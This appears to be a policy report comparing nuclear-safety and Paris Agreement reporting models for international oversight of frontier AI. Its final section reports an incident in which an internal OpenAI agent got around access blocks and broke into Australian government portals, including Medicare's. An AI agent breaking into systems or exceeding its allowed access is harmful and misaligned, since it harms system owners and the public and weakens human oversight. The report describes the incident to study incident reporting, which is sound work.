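*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 English-language works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field, selected through searches of academic databases and the web. Hatz sorts them into four areas: the early years of nuclear technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. She does not count the works in each area, but the first three deal largely with nuclear weapons, rivalry between great powers and international control. She cites ten works that discuss the IAEA as a model but does not discuss the Convention on Nuclear Safety.

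Her search could have missed a proposal based on the Convention. Her example search terms include "arms control", "nonproliferation" and "IAEA", but none specific to power plant safety, and she did not cover works in Chinese or other languages. Still, an English-language proposal would probably have mentioned the IAEA.

Nothing in Hatz's account of Cha's 2024 article suggests that it discusses the National Reports, even though the article is about the IAEA's nuclear safety regulation. Hatz lists it among works that present the agency as a model for tasks such as setting standards, promoting safe use and helping states cooperate. She also cites Cha on two limits of the comparison. Software is harder to monitor than nuclear material, and private companies dominate AI, whereas states controlled nuclear technology in its early years.

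The research on domestic safety regulation is closest in subject to the Convention. Hatz calls it relatively new and thinks the EU's AI Act and the national AI safety institutes may have prompted it. Some authors want developers to show that certain risks stay below thresholds set in advance, and several want a single outside body to oversee developers. Ortega recommends that developers decide beforehand which events count as reportable incidents, an issue the Convention's guidelines also raise under Article 19(6).

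These works mainly cover what a regulator should require from companies. They contain much less on how a foreign government could find out whether the regulator is doing its job, which is the main purpose of a National Report.

Ding's study of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China addresses that problem more directly. According to Hatz, Ding concluded that sharing complex safety technology requires close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information. A written report requires less trust because the state decides what to disclose, which also makes it weaker evidence.

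### The Convention's brief appearance

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) lists the Convention in a table under nuclear safety, together with the NPT and the two conventions that followed Chernobyl. A footnote adds that the Convention promotes continuous improvement through peer reviews. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the work, and many contributors came from Chinese companies and universities. They looked for lessons in climate change, trade, public health, aviation and shipping as well as nuclear safety.

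They conclude from these four treaties that AI governance should be "both coercive and cooperative". But the coercive part, the "rigorous inspections" they credit to the IAEA, comes from the NPT, not the Convention. A reader of the table could easily and mistakenly think that international inspectors enforce the safety of nuclear power plants.

The paper also warns that AI governance cannot simply copy existing institutions. To track technical risks, it recommends that the parties involved share information on the capabilities of advanced models and on safety incidents, and that countries publish joint tests. Governments would learn more from this about the models than about one another's regulators.

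The idea of using the Convention's method in other fields is older than the debate on frontier AI. A reading list from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2020) includes T. de Wright's article, written before the Fukushima accident, on the "incentive" concept in the nuclear safety conventions and its "possible extension to other sectors".

No government or researcher appears to have proposed that states report on their oversight of frontier AI under guidelines like those of the Convention. One likely reason is that people looked to nuclear precedents for something strict, and the Convention is among the mildest of them. It is also much less well known than the NPT.

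### Peer review between companies

In September 2026 David Victor, a professor of public policy, argued in the Los Angeles Times that AI companies should copy another part of the nuclear industry, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. American nuclear companies set it up after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 because they feared that one bad operator could destroy public confidence in all of them. Experts from each company inspect the others' plants through the institute. Victor credits it with making the industry safer and more profitable over nearly five decades. He sits on its independent advisory board, so he knows it well but is not neutral.

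Victor distinguishes two functions of regulation. One is to learn about new risks and how to avoid them, and the other is to impose rules and penalties. He thinks an industry body can do the first, because the companies have the best experts and a review by people who don't know what to look for can be worse than none. He would start with the big companies working in the United States and expand later.

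Victor expected that few AI companies would want to lend key employees to a reviewer or risk losing their intellectual property, so he suggested hiring engineers who were worried about AI and paying them well. He also acknowledged that companies that refused to join could undermine the scheme. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had just called for "embedded evaluators" inside AI companies, but Victor thought they would lack the necessary independence.

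The role of government is the hardest problem for Victor's argument. He accepts that companies regulate themselves partly because they fear stricter rules from the state, and that governments seem to have lost the ability to threaten this credibly. The nuclear institute developed alongside the NRC, which could license plants and penalise their owners. An AI institute without such a regulator would have to rely on companies' fear of a disaster, and Victor doubts that any incident so far has frightened them enough.

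The Convention also uses peer review, but its parties review the reports of states. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) explains that when many parties raise the same concern about a report, it signals that the state may need to change its safety regime. An inspector from a rival company may find a badly maintained pump or, at an AI company, a safety test that nobody ran, but a foreign regulator is better placed to notice that a government has given its inspectors too little money or too few powers. The two methods can be used together, as they are in nuclear power.

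### The sceptics and their critics

Several nuclear specialists advised against the comparison from the start. Backovsky and Bryson replied in a 2023 article for CIRSD, a research centre in Belgrade. They noted that supporters of an IAEA for AI included Altman and experts on AI ethics, while several opponents worked on nuclear policy.

*The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023), published by Chatham House, a British research institute, argues that methods like the IAEA's would not work for AI. Nuclear weapons need special materials such as plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which leave measurable traces, so inspectors can find them and governments can control who gets them. AI is largely software with countless ordinary uses, and anyone can copy an open-source model.

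Belfield answers that training a frontier model depends on physical equipment, namely huge numbers of advanced chips in large data centres. Many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, while export-controlled nuclear-related goods each have between six and 59 manufacturers. He admits that the argument would weaken if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, reduced the need for large data centres. Hatz's review adds two more problems. Chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and releasing a finished model for others to run has no real nuclear equivalent. Belfield therefore answers the objection for training the largest models, but not for their later spread.

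Afina and Lewis also argued in June 2023 that there was "no hard scientific evidence" of an existential risk from AI, whereas Hiroshima had shown what nuclear weapons do. They feared that talk of such a risk would distract from harms already happening, especially to ethnic minorities and people in developing countries.

The historical half of this argument is open to dispute. The Käte Hamburger Kolleg Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation* calls it too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima convinced world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Accascina, a former UN development official, pointed out in July 2026 that an arrangement between Washington and Moscow had looked politically impossible in 1953, four years before the IAEA began work. As for the evidence, Victor wrote in 2026 that hardly a week passed without a new sign that AI systems might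 get out of control, but such signs are not proof of an existential risk.

*Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) focuses on enforcement. The IAEA can inspect and report, but it cannot punish. When it found that Iran had broken the rules, sanctions depended on the UN Security Council, and the later agreement with Iran weakened after the United States withdrew in 2018. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons suspended Syria's privileges in 2021, but Russia, which supported Syria, blocked stronger measures in the Security Council.

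Wasil still saw some value in such bodies, because their inspectors gave other governments information they could trust. He also thought an agreement on AI might need to hold only long enough for people to learn how to control advanced systems. He considered verification essential to an agreement that bans dangerous research. The Convention would be a poor model for such an agreement, because a government could secretly run a forbidden project and still submit an excellent report.

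Afina and Lewis's technical objections do not apply to the Convention, because its review does not involve tracking any material. Wasil's political objection does apply, as the dispute over the Zaporizhzhia plant showed.

Hatz replies to the sceptics more generally that the comparison is useful even where the two fields differ, because it can show that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. This is a good reason to study nuclear history, but not to copy any particular institution. Afina and Lewis prefer other models, such as medicines regulation for the release of products. For an international body, they favour something like the UN's climate science panel or the International Telecommunication Union, which revises its rules regularly.

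### Who reports on AI, and to whom

Companies already write a good deal about the safety of their AI, and several governments have told them what to cover.

| Instrument | Who reports | To whom | Common format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima process reporting framework (2025) | Organisations that develop advanced AI and choose to take part | The public, on a website run by the OECD | A questionnaire in seven parts |
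| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | Companies that sign it | Mainly the European Commission's AI Office | Listed contents for safety reports, and a form for documenting models |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Large frontier developers | The public and the state's emergency services office | Listed contents |
| New York's RAISE Act (in effect from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | The public and the state | Listed contents |

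The Hiroshima framework is the most similar to the nuclear guidelines. The G7 countries agreed on a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023, and the OECD turned it into a questionnaire covering subjects such as identifying risks, information security and handling incidents. Companies answer the same questions in their own words, so readers can compare their answers. They report on themselves, as states do in National Reports, but unlike the Convention's parties, they do not have to answer written questions from one another.

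The European and American rules produce more specific information. A company that signs the EU code's chapter on safety must give the AI Office a report on each of its most capable models, normally before releasing it, and must report serious incidents. California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. This reporting is far quicker than the Convention's three-yearly national reports, and closer to the incident reports that a nuclear plant must make to its own regulator under Article 19(6).

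Comparing such reports is difficult in AI too. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* would base American regulation on existing elements such as companies' voluntary commitments and their work with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objected that the plan reads as a list of obligations but is a sequence with "unstated prerequisites". Its examples include comparable transparency reports. A government can require all companies to publish test results, but readers can't compare them until somebody has settled how to run the tests.

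The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is looser, as it is voluntary. According to the Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, which are all commitments for companies. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

### Reports by governments

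None of these instruments requires a state to report to other states on its own oversight. The two American state laws come closest, since they provide for government reports. From 2027, California's emergency services office must publish an annual summary of the incidents companies have reported, without naming the companies. New York is setting up an office that will assess large developers and report annually. Both reports are for a domestic audience and mainly concern the companies.

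Article 70 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires each member state to report to the Commission every two years on how much money and staff its national AI authorities have and whether that is enough. The nuclear guidelines suggest a very similar statement under Article 8(1) of the Convention. But the Commission's AI Office supervises the most capable general-purpose models, so the national reports largely leave out frontier AI. The Commission has to evaluate the AI Office separately by August 2028 and will send the results to the European Parliament and the member states' governments.

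The nearest equivalent to a National Report is in the Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which Scholefield and colleagues call the first legally binding international treaty on AI. Article 24 requires each party to report within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on how it has applied the treaty to public authorities and private companies. The parties will decide the format, much as the Convention on Nuclear Safety left its guidelines to its parties.

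This treaty is a weak basis for reports on frontier AI. Its subject is human rights and democracy, and it exempts national security and most research on systems that are not yet in use. Article 26 requires each party to have an independent oversight mechanism, but the article on reporting does not specifically mention that mechanism. China took no part in the negotiations.

The UN has concentrated on advice and discussion. Its scientific panel on AI released its first global assessment in Geneva in July 2026, and the General Assembly has established a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Accascina complains that the UN has no meaningful presence where companies develop frontier AI. The British and American governments test models under voluntary agreements with the companies, and he asks why the other 191 states should not have the same assurance. He wants a small UN unit to test models too.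 The two governments could meet part of his complaint less intrusively by reporting on their own testing and answering questions from the other states.

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to open a channel for AI incidents and begin a regular dialogue, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026). The next exchange is due by November. An incident channel resembles the Notification Convention of 1986 more than the Convention on Nuclear Safety.

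## Nuclear safety or climate: which reporting model fits frontier AI better

Governments that wanted to report to one another on their oversight of frontier AI could follow the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which sets common duties and advisory reporting guidelines, or the Paris Agreement, which lets each country set its own pledges but has binding reporting rules. The comparison of the two for AI, the calculation about speed and the sample entry on AI incidents are this report's own analysis.

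### Reporting under the Paris Agreement

A state's climate pledge might be, for example, to cut its total emissions by a certain percentage, to emit less per unit of economic output, or to carry out particular policies. In 2015 the parties agreed only that the information accompanying a pledge "may include, as appropriate" items such as a base year and a time frame.

They tightened this wording three years later. Under a decision in the UNFCCC's *Further guidance in relation to the mitigation section of decision 1/CP.21* (2018), published by the secretariat of the UN climate convention, states "shall provide" information on seven subjects with their second and later pledges:

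- the reference point, such as a base year and the level of emissions in it
- the time frame
- the sectors and gases that the pledge covers
- how the state prepared the pledge
- assumptions and methods
- why the state considers the pledge fair and ambitious
- how the pledge contributes to the aim of the climate convention.

*Technical Details*, by the research organisation WRI, describes these rules as much more detailed than the 2015 guidance. A state that pledges a 30% cut, for example, has to specify the starting year, the gases and sectors, and the deadline. But states must give this information only "as applicable", so a state that pledges policies instead of a numerical target can give other relevant information in place of a baseline figure.

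States then submit a transparency report every two years. Under the rules in UNFCCC (2018), most states must include an inventory of their greenhouse gas emissions and the information needed to track progress on their pledge. Developed countries must also report the support they give to developing ones.

The inventory rules are strict. States must use methods from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science panel. They must report seven gases in five sectors for every year since 1990, and convert the totals into tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent with the same set of factors. They may leave a source out of their estimates only if it probably accounts for less than 0.05% of national emissions or 500,000 tonnes, whichever is lower. If they change a method, they must recalculate the earlier years so that the change is not mistaken for a fall in emissions.

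The rules on tracking a pledge are looser. Each state chooses its own indicators, such as total emissions or the share of renewable energy, but must report each indicator's starting and latest values and compare them.

Some content is optional. States "should" report on how they are adapting to climate change, but don't have to. The least developed countries and small island states can decide how much of this to submit. Other developing countries can use lighter rules if they need to, such as reporting three gases instead of seven. They must say which rule they are relaxing, why, and when they expect to improve.

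Teams drawn from a roster of experts nominated by governments and international organisations then review the reports. They check whether a report follows the rules, consider the state's progress on its pledge, and identify improvements to its reporting. They must not judge whether the pledge or the state's domestic action is adequate, or whether a developing country needed the lighter rules.

The first biennial transparency reports were due by the end of 2024. In the presentation *Transparency Outlook*, Jigme (2026), a manager at the climate secretariat, counted 129 reports by February 2026. The secretariat organised 50 reviews in 2025 and planned another 32 for the first quarter of 2026. States must submit their next reports by 31 December 2026, according to the UNFCCC's *Second Biennial Transparency Reports*. Some may therefore have to write their second report soon after the review of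 their first, or even before it.

The UNFCCC secretariat's *Experience and challenges related to implementing Article 13 of the Paris Agreement* (2026) also collects governments' experience of the first round. Many governments had trouble telling compulsory items from optional ones. Many also relied heavily on foreign consultants, for example to track progress on pledges, partly because there were no standard indicators.

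### What each treaty makes binding

Article 8 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety requires a state to give its regulator adequate staff. A state with too few inspectors may be in breach of the treaty, but no rule requires its report to say how many it has. Under the Paris Agreement, by contrast, a large emitter can choose a weak target and is not in breach merely because it misses it, but it does break the rules if it leaves methane out of its inventory.

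C2ES's *Assessing the Mandate for MPG Review* (2026), a paper from an American climate research organisation, describes reporting and review under the Paris Agreement as binding legal obligations. The parties could make so much content compulsory without amending the treaty because Article 4 requires states to provide information in accordance with the parties' later decisions, and Article 13 contains a similar mandate. The Convention on Nuclear Safety has no comparable clause.

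Anyone drafting a treaty on AI would have to decide at the start whether the parties can later set compulsory content for the reports. A list written into the treaty would soon be out of date, but without the power to set compulsory content later, the parties would probably be left with non-binding guidance.

The Paris Agreement has stronger rules on what a state must disclose, but the Convention gives reviewers more freedom to criticise what the state does. A nuclear Country Group can record a Suggestion that a state needs to act to carry out its obligations better. The Paris experts can tell a state that its figures are incomplete, but not that its policy is too weak.

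### What decides the fit

Seven features of the subject seem to matter most in choosing between the two models.

| Feature | Nuclear safety | Climate | Frontier AI | Closer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common quantity | None agreed | Tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent | Computing power, a rough guide to risk | Nuclear |
| Separate regulator and operator | Yes | Not central | Separate companies, but new or missing regulators | Nuclear, in part |
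| Technical yardstick | IAEA standards, optional | IPCC methods, compulsory | None with similar standing | Neither |
| Reviewers | Other states, mainly their regulators | Experts from a roster | Few experts outside the companies | Nuclear |
| Secrecy | Security left out; debates confidential | Public reports; sensitive data combined or withheld | Commercial and military secrets close to the subject | Paris, in part |
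| States that matter most | 37 with plants | Nearly all | A handful | Nuclear |
| Interest in others' safety | Strong | Strong, but each state would like others to bear the cost | Strong, but states also compete | Between the two |

The most important difference between climate and frontier AI is probably that emissions have a common unit. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from, so countries can add up their emissions and compare them. Nobody has a comparable unit for the danger of an AI model.

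The computing power used to train a model is the nearest candidate for a common measure. It depends on physical chips, and Scholefield and colleagues cite researchers who think it can be detected and measured. But researchers disagree on whether to count only the initial training or also later refinement and use of the finished model. Better algorithms also let developers achieve more with the same computing power. Two governments could therefore report identical figures for models with very different abilities.

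Test results also have problems. Scholefield and colleagues reported in 2025 that researchers generally regarded model testing as an immature science, and that rewording a prompt could significantly alter a result. A model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. These problems are good reasons not to copy the Paris inventory but weaker reasons to avoid numbers altogether, because governments can count inspectors, completed tests and reported incidents without measuring risk.

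Frontier AI looks much more like nuclear power than like climate change in the separation of regulator and operator. A few companies build the models, and a state that oversees them can describe its own actions separately from theirs. But the nuclear guidelines are written for states with a regulator that licenses and inspects plants. The EU has an AI Office, while in the United States no federal body licenses frontier models, and a government centre tests them under voluntary agreements. An American report on the items under Article 8 would largely list gaps, though other governments might find that list useful.

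Frontier AI has no agreed technical standard for measurement, which is a reason not to make reporting methods compulsory yet. The IPCC published its inventory methods in 2006, twelve years before governments made them compulsory for reports under the Paris Agreement. If governments made AI reporting compulsory before agreeing on methods, each could choose a test that its own companies pass.

Either model could draw its reviewers from government AI safety institutes, which employ some of the few specialists outside the AI companies. The scope of the reviewers' comments matters more than who nominates them, because governments most need to know whether another state's oversight is good enough, and reviewers may not judge that under the Paris rules.

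Secrecy is harder to handle in AI than in nuclear safety or climate. The nuclear parties could leave security out of their reviews and still have plenty to discuss. In AI, protecting a model from theft is part of making it safe, and a model's ability to break into computers is both a danger to report and a military asset.

The Paris inventory has a sensible way to show what is missing. A state that has no figure must enter a code to explain why: the activity does not occur, the state has not estimated the emissions, the item does not apply, the figure appears elsewhere, or the figure is confidential. Nuclear National Reports have no such codes, so a reader may not notice that a subject is missing, as tsunamis were from Japan's chapter on siting. The Paris codes would be less useful if governments marked everything important as confidential.

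The small number of states involved also favours the nuclear model. Almost every country produces emissions, so the Paris rules have to suit both large economies and small islands, which accounts for much of their complexity. The most capable AI models come from a handful of countries, mainly the United States and China. Officials from these countries could read one another's reports closely and ask about differences, so a uniform format would matter less.

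But with so few states, the absence of one would do a lot of damage. Binding reporting rules do not stop a state from leaving. The United States left the Paris Agreement, which has such rules, in January 2026.

The nuclear model relies on states having an interest in one another's safety, and this is where its fit with AI is most doubtful. A country rarely gains from a badly run reactor abroad, because radioactive material can cross borders and an accident anywhere can turn the public against nuclear power. In climate policy, each state benefits from others' emissions cuts but pays for its own, and detailed figures help governments see who is doing their share. AI resembles both cases. Its accidents can cross borders, but Scholefield and colleagues warn that competition between states could lead them to neglect safety. A government might be willing to share what it learned from an accident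 but still refuse to tell a rival how it tests its best models.

### The case for the nuclear model

The best argument for the nuclear model is that governments could use it honestly now. They do not know how to express the risk from an AI model as a number, but they know what laws they have, which authority is responsible, how many people it employs and how it checks companies. Guidelines could set out these subjects in a fixed order, and foreign officials could then ask whether the arrangements were adequate.

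The nuclear approach may also be easier for reluctant governments to accept. The reporting items are advisory, so a government that skips one is not in breach, and the parties can add an item after an accident without waiting for ratification. If a government answers vaguely, the others can still send it written questions.

There are two serious objections. The first is that the treaty would need general duties, and governments may not agree on them. Nuclear regulators already had a body of safety principles to draw on in 1994, whereas governments and developers still dispute whether AI developers need a licence at all. The second is that states have repeatedly responded to advice on content with general answers where readers needed figures.

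### The case for the Paris model

The Paris model would let governments start without agreeing on policy. One might pledge to test every frontier model before release, another to inspect companies' security each year, and a third to fund research. Each would have to define its pledge, give a deadline, choose an indicator and report publicly on its progress. In the climate system, the reports also feed into a global stocktake every five years, which is meant to inform stronger pledges. The model could suit frontier AI, where nobody yet knows which policies work.

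It would also be harder to evade with general statements. Under rules like those of 2018, "we take AI testing seriously" would not count as a pledge. A state would have to write something specific, such as "our institute will test every model trained with more than a stated amount of computing power, from January 2028".

A state could still pledge something easy and report on it perfectly, and the reviewers could not object. Without a common quantity, nobody could add up the pledges to see whether they were enough, whereas climate officials can compare total emissions with a temperature goal. The first Paris reports also suggest that finding good indicators for AI would be hard, because governments struggled to find them for climate, where they had agreed on the main unit decades earlier.

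### Combining them, and the need for inspection

A combination looks better than either model alone. Governments could describe their laws, authorities and oversight under nuclear-style guidelines, and other states could judge whether these were adequate. A short compulsory annex could then contain a few facts with fixed definitions:

- the staff and budget of the responsible authority
- the number of frontier models it tested before release
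- the number of serious incidents, with dates.

For any blank, the state would have to enter one of the Paris codes.

The annex would have to stay short, because governments could dispute every figure it made compulsory. The nuclear parties have gone without common indicators since 1998. The Paris rules are also hard to revise. Governments must review them by 2028, and C2ES warns that this could reopen old political disputes. If the parties fail to agree, the existing rules stay in use. An AI annex could likewise keep definitions that no longer fit the technology.

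Some people would object that reporting isn't worth much without inspection. Under both models, reviewers mostly read what a state has written, and a state can report only what it knows. Scholefield and colleagues recommend that a network of AI safety institutes conduct compulsory audits of models, information security and company governance, and have the authority to pause development.

The objection holds for a treaty that bans dangerous research, where Wasil considered verification essential, but it is less persuasive for reports on oversight. A foreign government can learn from such a report, without sending an inspector, that an authority has twelve staff or no power to demand documents.

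The nuclear experience also suggests that AI may need national inspectors more urgently than international ones. The Convention works without international inspectors partly because most countries with reactors have their own, who supply much of what goes into the reports. If governments adopted the same reporting system for AI before they had inspectors inside the companies, their reports would largely repeat what the companies had told them.

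### How fast a report goes out of date

Unlike reactors, AI systems change a great deal in three years. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of tasks AI systems can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, doubles about every four months.

At that rate, the length of tasks AI systems can handle would double nine times in a three-year cycle, a 512-fold increase. If the best systems could handle one-hour tasks when a government wrote one report, they would handle 512-hour tasks, or about 13 weeks of full-time work, by the next.

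| Time between reports | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 0.75 | 1.7 times |
| One year | 3 | 8 times |
| Two years (Paris Agreement) | 6 | 64 times |
| Three years (Convention on Nuclear Safety) | 9 | 512 times |

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. Over three years, task length would grow by a factor of 64 if it doubled every six months, and by a factor of 4,096 if it doubled every three months. The trend may also slow down or stop. Task length measures ability, so a factor of 512 does not mean that AI becomes 512 times as dangerous. But even a factor of 64 would make a three-year-old description of a country's most capable systems nearly useless.

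The time between submission and review also matters. In the last nuclear cycle, more than seven months passed between the deadline for National Reports and the review meeting, long enough for task length to grow by a factor of about 3.6. The Paris system is not much quicker, since the latest figures in an inventory can be two years old when a state submits it.

Information about institutions stays accurate for longer. A law that lets an authority demand test results will probably still be in force in three years, though its staff's ability to interpret them may change within months. A reasonable timetable would therefore have a full report every three years, a few pages of updated facts every year, and separate notification of serious incidents within days. Only the few states with frontier developers would need to write the yearly updates, which would otherwise burden small countries already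 struggling with both existing systems.

### An incident entry for AI

Article 19(6) of the Convention, on reporting incidents to the regulator, is one of the easier parts to adapt. The left column summarises the six items in the IAEA guidelines. The right column is a hypothetical version for AI, in which "authority" means whatever government body is responsible for frontier AI.

| Nuclear guidelines | Hypothetical AI version |
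|---|---|
| Arrangements and requirements for reporting incidents to the regulator | Whether developers must report incidents, and to which authority; who must inform affected organisations and foreign governments |
| Criteria and procedures, including for near misses | What counts as an incident; time limits; whether the rules cover systems in training, in testing or in internal use |
| Statistics for the past three years | Incidents in the past 12 months, with the dates of occurrence, discovery and notification, and who discovered each |
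| Documentation and publication | Which records of a system's actions developers must keep, and for how long; what they or the authority publish |
| Policy on using the INES scale | Which severity scale the state uses, if any |
| Regulatory review and control | How the authority checks that developers find and report incidents |

A breach in Australia is a good test of this entry. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs it from government emails and text messages. In June 2026 OpenAI had an internal agent research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It failed to obtain non-public data from one Australian health agency. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

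OpenAI's security staff had recorded the breach by 12 August, after searching back through billions of runs. On 10 September they emailed an inbox meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. Officials noticed the email the next afternoon, and the news took nine days to reach bodies including the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September.

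The first item could have been useful before any of this happened. If Australia had answered it in early 2026, it would have had to say that it had no compulsory reporting regime for cybersecurity incidents involving AI. The government was still considering one when OpenAI gave evidence to a parliamentary inquiry, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

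The United States would have had to describe a mix of state laws and voluntary arrangements. Another government could then have asked, "If an American company's agent breaks into our systems, who has to tell us, and how soon?" An unsatisfactory answer would have exposed the problem months before the breach. But somebody would have had to think of the question, and the nuclear parties often focused on the kind of accident they had just seen.

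Whether the breach counted would have depended on the criteria. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called its impact "relatively minor". OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and found no evidence that it had seen patient records. A rule that counted only incidents causing serious harm would probably have excluded the breach, and a rule limited to publicly released models would also have excluded it. A reporting item on near misses and internal systems would address both gaps.

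The statistics would have been wrong at first. If annual reports had been due on 1 September 2026, an honest Australian report would have omitted the breach, because Australia did not hear of it until nine days after the deadline. OpenAI had by then known about it for at least 20 days. An American report could have included it only if OpenAI had told an American authority. On the three-year nuclear timetable, the breach would not have appeared until the reports due in late August 2028, more than two years after it happened.

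The reported figures later rose. Australian officials first said the agents' contact with three other government websites appeared normal. OpenAI later confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government sites. By the time of the inquiry, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents and was still searching about 50 petabytes of records.

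The Paris rule on recalculation would help here. Each new report would correct the figures for earlier years and explain the change, so that a thorough search did not look like a sudden rise in incidents. Governments would also need a rule against double counting, since the United States and Australia might both list the same breach.

Foreign governments would learn more from the dates than from the total delay. At most 54 days passed between the breach and OpenAI's internal record of it, and at least 29 more passed before the company sent its email. A government that saw only the 83-day total might demand faster notification, but faster detection would have saved more time if OpenAI did not discover the breach until shortly before 12 August. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the inquiry that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, but that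 he now thought it better to share partial information early.

The item on severity would have produced very little information, because governments have no agreed scale for AI incidents. INES would be a useful precedent because it can rate a failure of safety systems even when nobody is hurt. On a similar scale, the Medicare breach would score low for harm but higher for loss of control, because the agent got around the blocks on its access.

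The last item would probably have been the hardest to answer. Australia could have described its own response to the breach. Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026) and that its lessons would inform planned legislation on AI standards (Infosecurity Magazine, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). But Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not sent the email.

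No authority is likely to repeat OpenAI's search, which was costing the company more than $500,000 a day and using about 7,000 specialised chips. Inspectors could more realistically examine how the company searched and check a sample of its records. Without that access, a government can only pass on what developers say. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it knew of no incidents involving its own systems and Australian government websites. Australia could include that statement in a national report but could not confirm it from the report alone.
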